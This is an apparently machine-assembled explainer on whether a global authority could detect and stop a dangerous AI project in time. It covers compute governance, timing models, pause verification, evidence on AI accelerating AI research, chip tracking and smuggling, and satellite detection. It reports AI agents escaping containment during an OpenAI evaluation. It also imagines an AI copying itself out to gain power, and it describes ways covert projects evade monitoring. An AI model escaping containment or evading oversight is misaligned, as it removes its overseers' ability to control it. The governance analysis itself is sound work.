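# Could a global or galactic authority detect and stop an emerging advanced AI in time?

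## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI governance is the study and practice of the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). One of its harder problems is whether any authority could detect a dangerous AI while people are still building it, or just after it begins to act, and stop it before it becomes too powerful to stop. Most writers on the problem consider an authority over the whole Earth, but some philosophers consider one that governs many star systems.

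An *emerging advanced AI* is an AI system, or a project building one, that could soon outperform human experts in most fields but that people can still stop by ordinary means, such as cutting the power or seizing the machines. *Escalation* is the change from that stage to one where nobody can stop the AI or whoever controls it. The *authority* is any national, global or galactic body responsible for detecting and stopping such an AI.

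How urgent the question looks depends on how fast one expects escalation to be. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect AI to go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and potentially much faster. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI, and they list this expectation among the assumptions that readers may reject. Readers who expect slower escalation would give the authority a later deadline, but its task would be the same.

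### Four steps and a deadline

To stop a project in time, an authority has to get through four steps. A signal appears: an infrared camera on a satellite, say, picks up unusual heat from a warehouse. Someone interprets it, and works out whether the warehouse holds AI chips or something duller. Someone with the standing to do so decides on a response. Then someone acts, by sending inspectors or switching off the electricity, or by rougher means. The condition for success is a simple sum:

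wait for a signal + interpretation + decision + action < time to escalation

Once someone has interpreted the signal correctly, the authority has a finding. The *response window* is the time between that finding and the last moment when acting on it would still help. The times taken by each step add up, so time saved on one step can be used on another. If satellites spot a building site a year earlier, diplomats have another year to negotiate. Reliability is less forgiving because the steps' chances of success multiply. If each of the four steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about two times in three.

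Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask for warning signs that are "early and reliable". Early means before the offender has gained any meaningful advantage, and reliable means that a violation would very probably be detected. These two goals conflict. A half-built hall with a large power line is early but weak evidence. Waiting six months would provide better evidence but leave six months less to respond. Barnett and Scher note that false alarms could be harmful too, and they leave the right balance between missed dangers and false alarms as an open research question.

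A step between detecting an AI and stopping it can also be missing. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without assigned staff, a warning could arrive within a second and then sit unread.

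### How people make a frontier AI, and why the chips are the thing to watch

The signals an authority could detect depend on what it takes to build an advanced AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical ingredients: data, algorithms and computing power, or *compute*. Skilled people have to put them together. The result is a model, which can be treated here as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The data are largely text and images, much of it from the internet. The algorithms, written as code, determine the model's structure and how it learns. Compute comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Many of these chips are descended from the graphics processors (GPUs) in gaming machines.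 "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

*Training* is the stage when the model learns. The chips process the data, check the model's predictions, adjust the weights slightly and repeat this an enormous number of times. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, and happens each time someone asks it a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but models give so many answers that inference takes up most of the world's AI compute, according to Sastry and colleagues.

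An AI project is easier to find during training than afterwards, because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. An authority can look for a very large building while training is under way, but afterwards it has to look for a file of model weights. For the top downloadable models, that file is about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized disk. Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. An authority may therefore have to act before training ends, well before the AI has done any harm.

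Compute is by far the easiest of the three ingredients to monitor, because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms can be copied and sent across borders in moments. Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties. Large-scale AI work is detectable, since it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips can be kept from a buyer much more easily than ideas can. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. And the supply chain is narrow, with a handful of companies dominating chip design, chip manufacturing and the machines that print the circuits.

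Two years later, Barnett still finds that supply chain extremely concentrated, and he adds that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. He also points out that the danger depends on the absolute number of untracked chips rather than the percentage. If the world had ten million AI chips and an authority had tracked 99 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a training run at the top of Barnett's range.

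One reason to doubt that compute will stay easy to monitor is *algorithmic progress*, improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates of its speed that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. If a capability needs 100,000 GPUs today, two years of progress at the slow rate would reduce that to about 11,000, assuming the same chips and length of run. That is still a large data centre. At the fast rate, the capability would need only 28 GPUs, which would fit in a cupboard. An authority that watches only large sites could therefore remain effective for many years or hardly any, and nobody can currently tell which.

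The other reason is *inference scaling*. Developers can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running it many times on the same problem, sometimes using about as much compute as a small training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, so legal thresholds on training compute can serve only as a first screen. Barnett is less pessimistic. If it takes a lot of compute to make a model dangerous this way, the work may be practical only in large clusters that the authority is already watching. Both could be right about different models. The disagreement depends on how much inference is enough to be dangerous, which no one has established.

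### Who or what the authority has to catch

Four quite different things could slip past an authority, and a method that catches one of them may be useless against another.

A *covert project* is AI development that someone hides from the authority, usually on undeclared chips. A state is the most formidable organiser of one because it has money, territory and military sites that it can close to inspectors for plausible-sounding reasons. Barnett points out that states which see a ban coming might stockpile chips beforehand. But he also notes that so few researchers can advance the frontier of AI that a government might struggle to gather them into a secret programme unnoticed.

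When a declared developer breaks the rules, the authority already knows where its data centre is. A *declared site* is a data centre that its owner has reported to the authority and opened to its checks. The authority still has to find out what the machines inside are computing. Wasil and colleagues organise their survey around this distinction between an unauthorised data centre and an unauthorised training run at a known one. Electricity use, for instance, could reveal roughly how large a site is, but it is a much poorer guide to whether the site spent last month working on a permitted chatbot or a forbidden successor.

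The threat could also come from a small group, such as a start-up, a criminal gang or a few researchers with a grievance. The price of chips currently keeps such groups from training a frontier model. Algorithmic progress gradually weakens that protection, and the theft or open release of a trained model removes it immediately, because the group then only has to run the model. In Barnett's limiting case, a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks control through compute would probably be infeasible by then.

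The last case is an AI system that acts without its developer's permission. Nobody need be hiding anything, and the developer may be as surprised as the authority. This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation at the company OpenAI, its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a scientific panel of the United Nations (UN) called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says he believes that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover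 would, without the ambition to take over. The earliest signal of such an event is likely to be in the developer's own logs, where an employee would be the first person to interpret it.

These cases can also turn into one another. Barnett and Scher's example of an emergency is an AI that copies itself out of its developer's computers and tries to gain power. If it ran on a few rented chips, it would look to the authority much like a small group, except that it would have no members to arrest.

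### Singletons, and the trouble with many deciders

An authority may find a dangerous project and still lack the power to stop it, because the project's owner answers to no one. Suppose two countries both think an advanced AI would be dangerous, and each would rather both stopped than both continued. Each also fears that if it stops alone, the other will pull ahead. Both therefore have a reason to continue unless they have some means of *verification*, which is a way to gain justified confidence that the other is keeping to agreed rules. Companies face a similar problem. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards, and that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

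The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the arrangement that would remove the difficulty a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. Bostrom says a singleton could take many forms, such as a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart. It could even be a moral code, if enough people adopted it and enforced it on one another.

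According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and he lists dangerous arms races first among these. He says only that such problems *may* be unsolvable in a world with a large number of independent agencies at the top. Most frontier AI developers are currently in the United States and China, so an agreement among a few governments might be enough. Barnett and Scher hope for such an agreement. They want an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI worldwide, and they name the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states as possible holders of it. They also describe a world with no joint authority, in which great powers hold one another back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They doubt that this would stay stable, because it works only while each side can see into the other's projects,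 and can wreck them, faster than the other can gain a decisive advantage.

A singleton can by definition prevent every threat to its own supremacy, including an emerging AI. A world government that missed such a threat would turn out never to have been a singleton. Calling an authority a singleton therefore specifies how good its satellites and inspectors would have to be, without showing that they could be that good.

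Distance makes the standard harder to meet. A government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton, on Bostrom's account, if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth, and a galactic authority would have to hold its position across every settled system. Nor is success plainly desirable. When a single state goes bad, others can overtake it, intervene or take in the people who leave. A bad singleton has no outside, and Bostrom thinks that one might last for ever if its surveillance were good enough. (He later returned to surveillance with a proposal for watching whole populations.)

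### What exists in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, no singleton existed, and no global body had the power to inspect an AI project and stop it. A government with convincing evidence of a dangerous project abroad would have had to act alone or persuade other governments.

Some countries and blocs have binding rules. Biometric Update mentions duties under the European Union's AI Act and Californian law. But no federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report security incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, and Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. The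 Chinese government has far more power over its companies, but Delo reports that oversight there is split among several agencies, some of which have too little technical skill.

International efforts to govern AI are still mostly talk. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreed that human beings should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The report mentions no inspectors to check that they keep this promise. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI, which the UN set up in August 2025, as bodies that assess evidence and build agreement. In September, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, but neither the United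 States nor China signed. Even the UN's role as a place for discussion is in dispute. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 25 November a draft that would affirm the UN's part in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI passed by only 79 votes to 57, over the objections of the United States and the European Union.

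## How much time there is to act

To stop an emerging AI, an authority has to detect and interpret the signal, decide what to do, and respond before escalation is complete. Summits and votes take months, which is fast enough only if escalation takes longer. Nobody knows any of these times in advance, so the most anyone can do is assign them rough averages and estimate how often the authority would act in time.

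### A simple model of the race

Suppose the authority detects projects at a constant rate *d* per month, so that detection takes 1/*d* months on average. Escalation also comes at a constant rate, *e*, and takes 1/*e* months on average. Once the authority has a finding, it needs a fixed *r* months to decide and respond. To succeed, it has to detect the project before escalation happens, which has a probability of *d*/(*d* + *e*). Escalation then has to hold off for another *r* months, which has a probability of exp(−*er*). Multiplying the two gives

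chance of success = *d*/(*d* + *e*) × exp(−*er*)

Suppose detection takes six months on average and the response takes three months. If escalation takes 18 months on average, the authority has a 75 per cent chance of detecting the AI before it escalates, and then about an 85 per cent chance of completing its response in time. Its overall chance of success is about 63 per cent. If escalation takes three months on average, the chances of timely detection and response fall to about 33 and 37 per cent, and the overall chance of success falls to about 12 per cent.

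The table shows how much the authority would gain by improving one delay at a time.

| Authority's performance | Success if escalation averages 18 months | Success if escalation averages 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Detection averages 6 months, response takes 3 | 63% | 12% |
| Detection averages 3 months | 73% | 18% |
| Response takes 1.5 months | 69% | 20% |
| Detection is immediate | 85% | 37% |
| Response is immediate | 75% | 33% |

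Halving the detection time helps more than halving the response time when escalation is slow, but slightly less when it is fast. In the fast case, an authority with perfect satellites would still fail nearly two times in three if it took three months to respond. Even against a slow, 18-month escalation, an authority that responded within a month would need to detect projects in less than a month on average to succeed nine times in ten.

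These numbers are only illustrative, and the constant rates are the weakest part of the model. Constant rates make the authority as likely to find a project in its first week as in a week a year later. Real signals grow with the project, from nothing at an empty site to the power line and extensive cooling that a hall of 50,000 chips needs. Escalation is also unlikely in the first week, because a project can't escalate before it has chips.

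These results depend heavily on the assumption that escalation time varies. If escalation always took exactly 18 months, instead of 18 on average, the authority in the first row would succeed 92 per cent of the time. If it always took exactly three months, the authority would never succeed, because the response alone would take that long. The model also treats the two rates as independent, but they may not be, since better algorithms could make a project both faster and small enough to hide.

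### Why a pause can shorten the time available

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rival countries that both agree to stop making their AI more capable. Gan argues that the longer the pause lasts, the less time each country would have to react if the other secretly carried on.

The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters whose published medians for the same period range from 9 to 18 months. With a nine-month average, the simple formula above gives the authority about a 43 per cent chance. The forecasts also allow for much longer periods, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 3.6 years in the fastest forecast and more than 15.5 years in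 the slowest. Progress speeds up along the way. In Gan's calibration, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so an authority that waited until a project was halfway would already be in something like the fast case.

One country starts six months ahead of the other. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's knowledge. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and at first supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

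Now suppose the leader stops. The follower still has things to learn from it, but fewer as the gap narrows, and towards the end it has to rely almost entirely on its own slow research. Its *catch-up time* is therefore 12 months, twice its original lag. For a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed, Gan derives

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio, when the leader stops, of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research. The more a follower has relied on the leader's ideas, the longer it takes to catch up once the leader stops producing them.

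If both countries pause and the follower cheats, the leader has to notice and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time available for this the response window. It starts when the cheating starts, so it has to cover both detection and response. This is a broader use of the term than in the previous section.

The window shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause, for paying customers and for safety research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Returns to research diminish, so research capacity doubles only once a year. Although the capability gap stays the same during the pause, the follower can close it faster the longer it waits to cheat. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, one that waits a year needs 8.61 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.74 months.

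A fixed inspection standard can therefore become useless as a pause goes on. Suppose inspectors promise to detect cheating within a year, and they detect a breach ten months after it began. If the breach began on the first day of the pause, the leader still has two months before the follower overtakes it. If it began a year into the pause, the follower overtook the leader more than a month before inspectors detected the breach.

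### When deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth

More monitoring can make up for having less time to act, but it costs more. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. A country whose cheating is caught in time ends up in a race and receives 1.0. With those payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent.

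Gan measures monitoring by how many findings per month it would produce, on average, against a cheat. If the window for catching the cheat halves, this rate has to double to keep the chance of catching it at 32 per cent. Each country is 1.5 better off in a joint pause than in a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, spending 1.5 would produce an average of one finding every 18 months.

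At that rate, it takes 6.89 months, the critical window, to build up a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. At month 24 the countries could still deter each other, but in Gan's example neither would agree to pay for the monitoring.

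This date depends heavily on the price of monitoring. Halving the price keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example. If the price doubles, the two countries never agree. The limit comes earlier, at month 10.9, if the leader reacts slowly and needs two months to restart, and also if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. A longer takeoff barely matters here, since stretching it to 36 months moves the limit only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. Plan A, a proposal for a five-year pause, would need much cheaper monitoring than the example assumes, or some other way to delay the limit.

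Gan suggests that both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, which would make a joint pause safer and so more valuable to each of them. In the example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5.

Rivals that are closer together have less time. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader and made all its progress through its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window from the first day, so the agreement could not begin at the baseline price.

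All of these dates depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration, including the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. Gan says that some of the values behind these inputs are not based on evidence. The model also has no false alarms. With Gan's numbers, a leader that never noticed the cheating would still be the first to reach the top of the capability scale, after the scheduled end of the pause. How soon the leader notices therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to do something irreversible.

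In Gan's model, countries respond to cheating by restarting their own programmes, which restores the race and lets the offending project carry on. The model is therefore not a forecast for a world authority, which would have to stop the project. A 32 per cent chance of detection may be enough to deter a government that has something to lose, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. A world authority would need a much higher chance of detection. Cutting a cheat's chance of success to 10 per cent, even on the first day of the pause, would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for in the example.

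A true singleton could raise taxes for monitoring without needing the two countries to agree. But the physical part of Gan's argument would still apply, because anyone who breaks a pause can use the chips that accumulated during it. In the model, the window for action shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so an authority that froze the stock of chips as well as the training runs would keep the window from shrinking.

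### Whether AI can speed up its own development

The case for a short escalation depends on a feedback loop called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, which then help more. The loop could speed up or stall, depending on whether the help grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a condition that researchers can try to measure. The condition depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a given capability takes less compute to train. It concerns the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and compute and human labour stay the same. Economists call this percentage an elasticity, and its critical value is 1.

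If the elasticity is 0.5, doubling efficiency increases the flow of improvements by only 41 per cent. Because the flow has grown less than efficiency itself, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls by 29 per cent, and progress gradually fizzles out. If the elasticity is 1.5, the same doubling raises the growth rate by 41 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It may not last, because the elasticity can fall later.

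They add two effects to get the total. The first is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors because people find the easy ideas first. The second is a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its two links, so if either is weak, the loop is weak. A shortage of chips for experiments could weaken it, as could poor judgement by the AI about which experiments to run.

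Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration in AI progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Their rough calculation from the gains that AI engineers report gives about 9 per cent. However, they find that this figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

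Failing this test would not make progress slow, because the test holds compute fixed while companies keep buying chips. For an authority with a deadline, it makes little difference whether a dangerous system arrives early because of a feedback loop or because someone built a larger data centre. But if the loop takes hold, past rates of progress stop being a safe guide to the deadline.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He cites OpenAI's figures on its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help only 86 per cent of the time. The longest tasks they could complete with 80 per cent reliability were about 15 minutes long. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could complete tasks of about three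 hours with the same reliability on a standard coding benchmark, so real research looks much harder than the benchmark. Anthropic reported that its AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of its research tasks, but completed none of them alone.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, describes a related argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve suddenly at AI research, because he thinks it resembles mathematics, where they went from failing at sums to solving famous problems in about three years.

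### What the measurements of 2026 show

By spring there was already public evidence of faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data the researchers had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering). These findings did not show that AI was speeding up its own development.

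Anthropic has a safety threshold for AI speeding up AI research. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI, rather than extra compute, must plausibly have caused the increase (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

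A review from May gave some reason to be wary of such a verdict. METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, had examined Anthropic's earlier case about automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

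Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data and interview its researchers for 11 weeks, and METR published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speed-up, and METR's guess that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI.

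Five days later, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the August verdict no longer describes the company's position.

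Infobae lists several of METR's own doubts about its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR gave little weight to a staff poll in which people said that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He defends the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

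These findings weaken part of the sceptical case. Naam wrote in September that there was no sign yet of an acceleration, but one leading company now shows signs of one. His point about autonomy has held up better. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them, and that fully autonomous contributions do not yet drive the work. So a company can roughly double its pace while people still direct the research, and an authority that treated full automation as its warning sign would miss the acceleration.

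It is still unclear whether the speed-up compounds. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, calculates that if each gain feeds the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, who was already alarmed by July's escape at OpenAI, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. None of them claims to know. One company's index over one year cannot settle whether Cunningham and colleagues' condition has been met, since only two months earlier they used different data and put the elasticity below the threshold.

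An authority that waits for visible acceleration could act too late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. This can also happen across a whole industry that shares its improvements, even when no single company has reached that point, so an inspector at each laboratory might see nothing decisive.

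The Anthropic case gives a rough idea of the delay. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear once METR added the unreleased models. Anthropic had already estimated speed-ups of at least 1.5 and 1.7 times in its own reports on its models, but the independent measurement came 13 months after the speed-up began, even though the company had invited the inspectors in. With the same delay, an authority would have five months left to decide and respond in an 18-month escalation, but would get the measurement of a nine-month escalation four months after it ended.

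## Finding large computing sites that nobody has declared

Nobody running a covert project will invite an authority in the way Anthropic invited METR, so the authority first has to find the project. It can do this by noticing that chips have gone missing or by spotting the building where they ended up. A large site is hard to supply, build, power and cool without leaving traces, but the people hiding it will know which traces the authority is looking for.

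### Following chips from the factory

Fewer than 20 factories make the world's AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a system for doing this and tracking the chips afterwards in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Every company that handles a chip would record where it goes next, and the final owner would register it with a central office. Inspectors would later visit the owner's data centre and look for a random sample of the chips that should be there. None of this needs new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

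If the totals don't match, the authority knows something is wrong before it has seen any building. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it could account for the equivalent of only about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and the records don't indicate where they are now.

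A register would also begin with a large gap, because millions of AI chips are already in use and nobody has kept a central list of them. Once a chip drops out of the records, it is hard to find again, because it is not radioactive and looks like any other computer part from a distance.

### What smuggling shows about sales controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smuggling that followed is the best available evidence of how well sales controls work against people determined to evade them.

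Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An *H100-equivalent* is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. If training a frontier model takes 100,000 GPUs, which is Barnett's upper figure, the median amount is enough to train six at once.

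Epoch made its estimate in two ways. The first starts with the chips that indictments and investigative journalism allege were diverted or went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in total, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the amount each probably sells. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. These are reasonably close, though some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both.

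The weakest input to Epoch's estimate is the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch uses a range of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier, CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together, and compares it to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

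One scheme may account for a large part of this. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, and he has pleaded not guilty. Epoch estimates the alleged shipments at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although some may never have reached China. Public records can also reveal much smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026.

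Investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace the earlier shipments too. The final count may therefore be fairly complete, but it may come too late for an authority with a deadline. In the Supermicro case, US officials put a hold on shipments to the alleged front company long before the indictment made the allegations public.

Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden. Selling them is legal inside China, and many may be running in ordinary commercial data centres that satellites can photograph. The smuggling estimates measure how many chips can escape sales controls, which is different from how many a government could then conceal.

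### Checking a chip's location from afar

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second. If a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply a hundredth of a second later, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Using servers in several countries can narrow down the location further. This method could show whether a chip is in Malaysia or Beijing, but not which building it is in.

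A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. Having another computer reply in the chip's place works better, so each chip has to sign its replies with a secret key that nobody can copy. Scher and Thiergart think that the keys in existing chips are probably not safe from the most capable governments, and that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. It might be quicker to seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a small security processor, which could destroy the chip if someone opened the case. They allow one or two years to develop this and another year to produce and fit it, but someone would have to find the chips before fitting the cases.

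A covert project could keep its chips offline. If owners have to keep their chips reachable, 5,000 chips that stop responding would be a serious warning, but the authority would still have to find them. Location checks also miss rented computing power, because the chips stay where they should be while someone elsewhere uses them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

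In early December 2026, no US law required location checks, but Congress was close to passing one. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track their advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

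The Chip Security Act might not lead to location checks by signal. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company statements as alternatives. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a method. It called for "periodic" inspections but didn't require them to be unannounced, so an owner who knew the date could hide evidence beforehand.

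The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that they could do it. Shortly before the December hearings, Nvidia announced that it would require certain foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology. Neither the proposed rules nor Nvidia's requirement would cover Huawei's chips, which are made and used in China.

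### What a large site looks like from above

Construction is usually the earliest visible sign of a large site. Free satellite images are too coarse to show much detail, but they appear often and can reveal newly cleared land and the shells of buildings. An analyst needs commercial images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less to see most of the equipment around the buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that a warehouse is easy to mistake for a data hall, since both are large and flat-roofed. Loading bays and lorries around the edges suggest a warehouse. A smaller data centre may give no sign of construction, because its owner can install it in an existing building.

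A data centre also needs a lot of electricity, and its power equipment can help reveal it. In the United States, a substation usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, and backup diesel generators stand in rows beside the halls. The generators need air-quality permits, which often list their number and capacity, but a covert project won't apply for one. In China, a substation is often inside a building, and power cables can run underground. High electricity use also reveals little about what a site does, because an aluminium smelter or an ordinary data centre may use as much.

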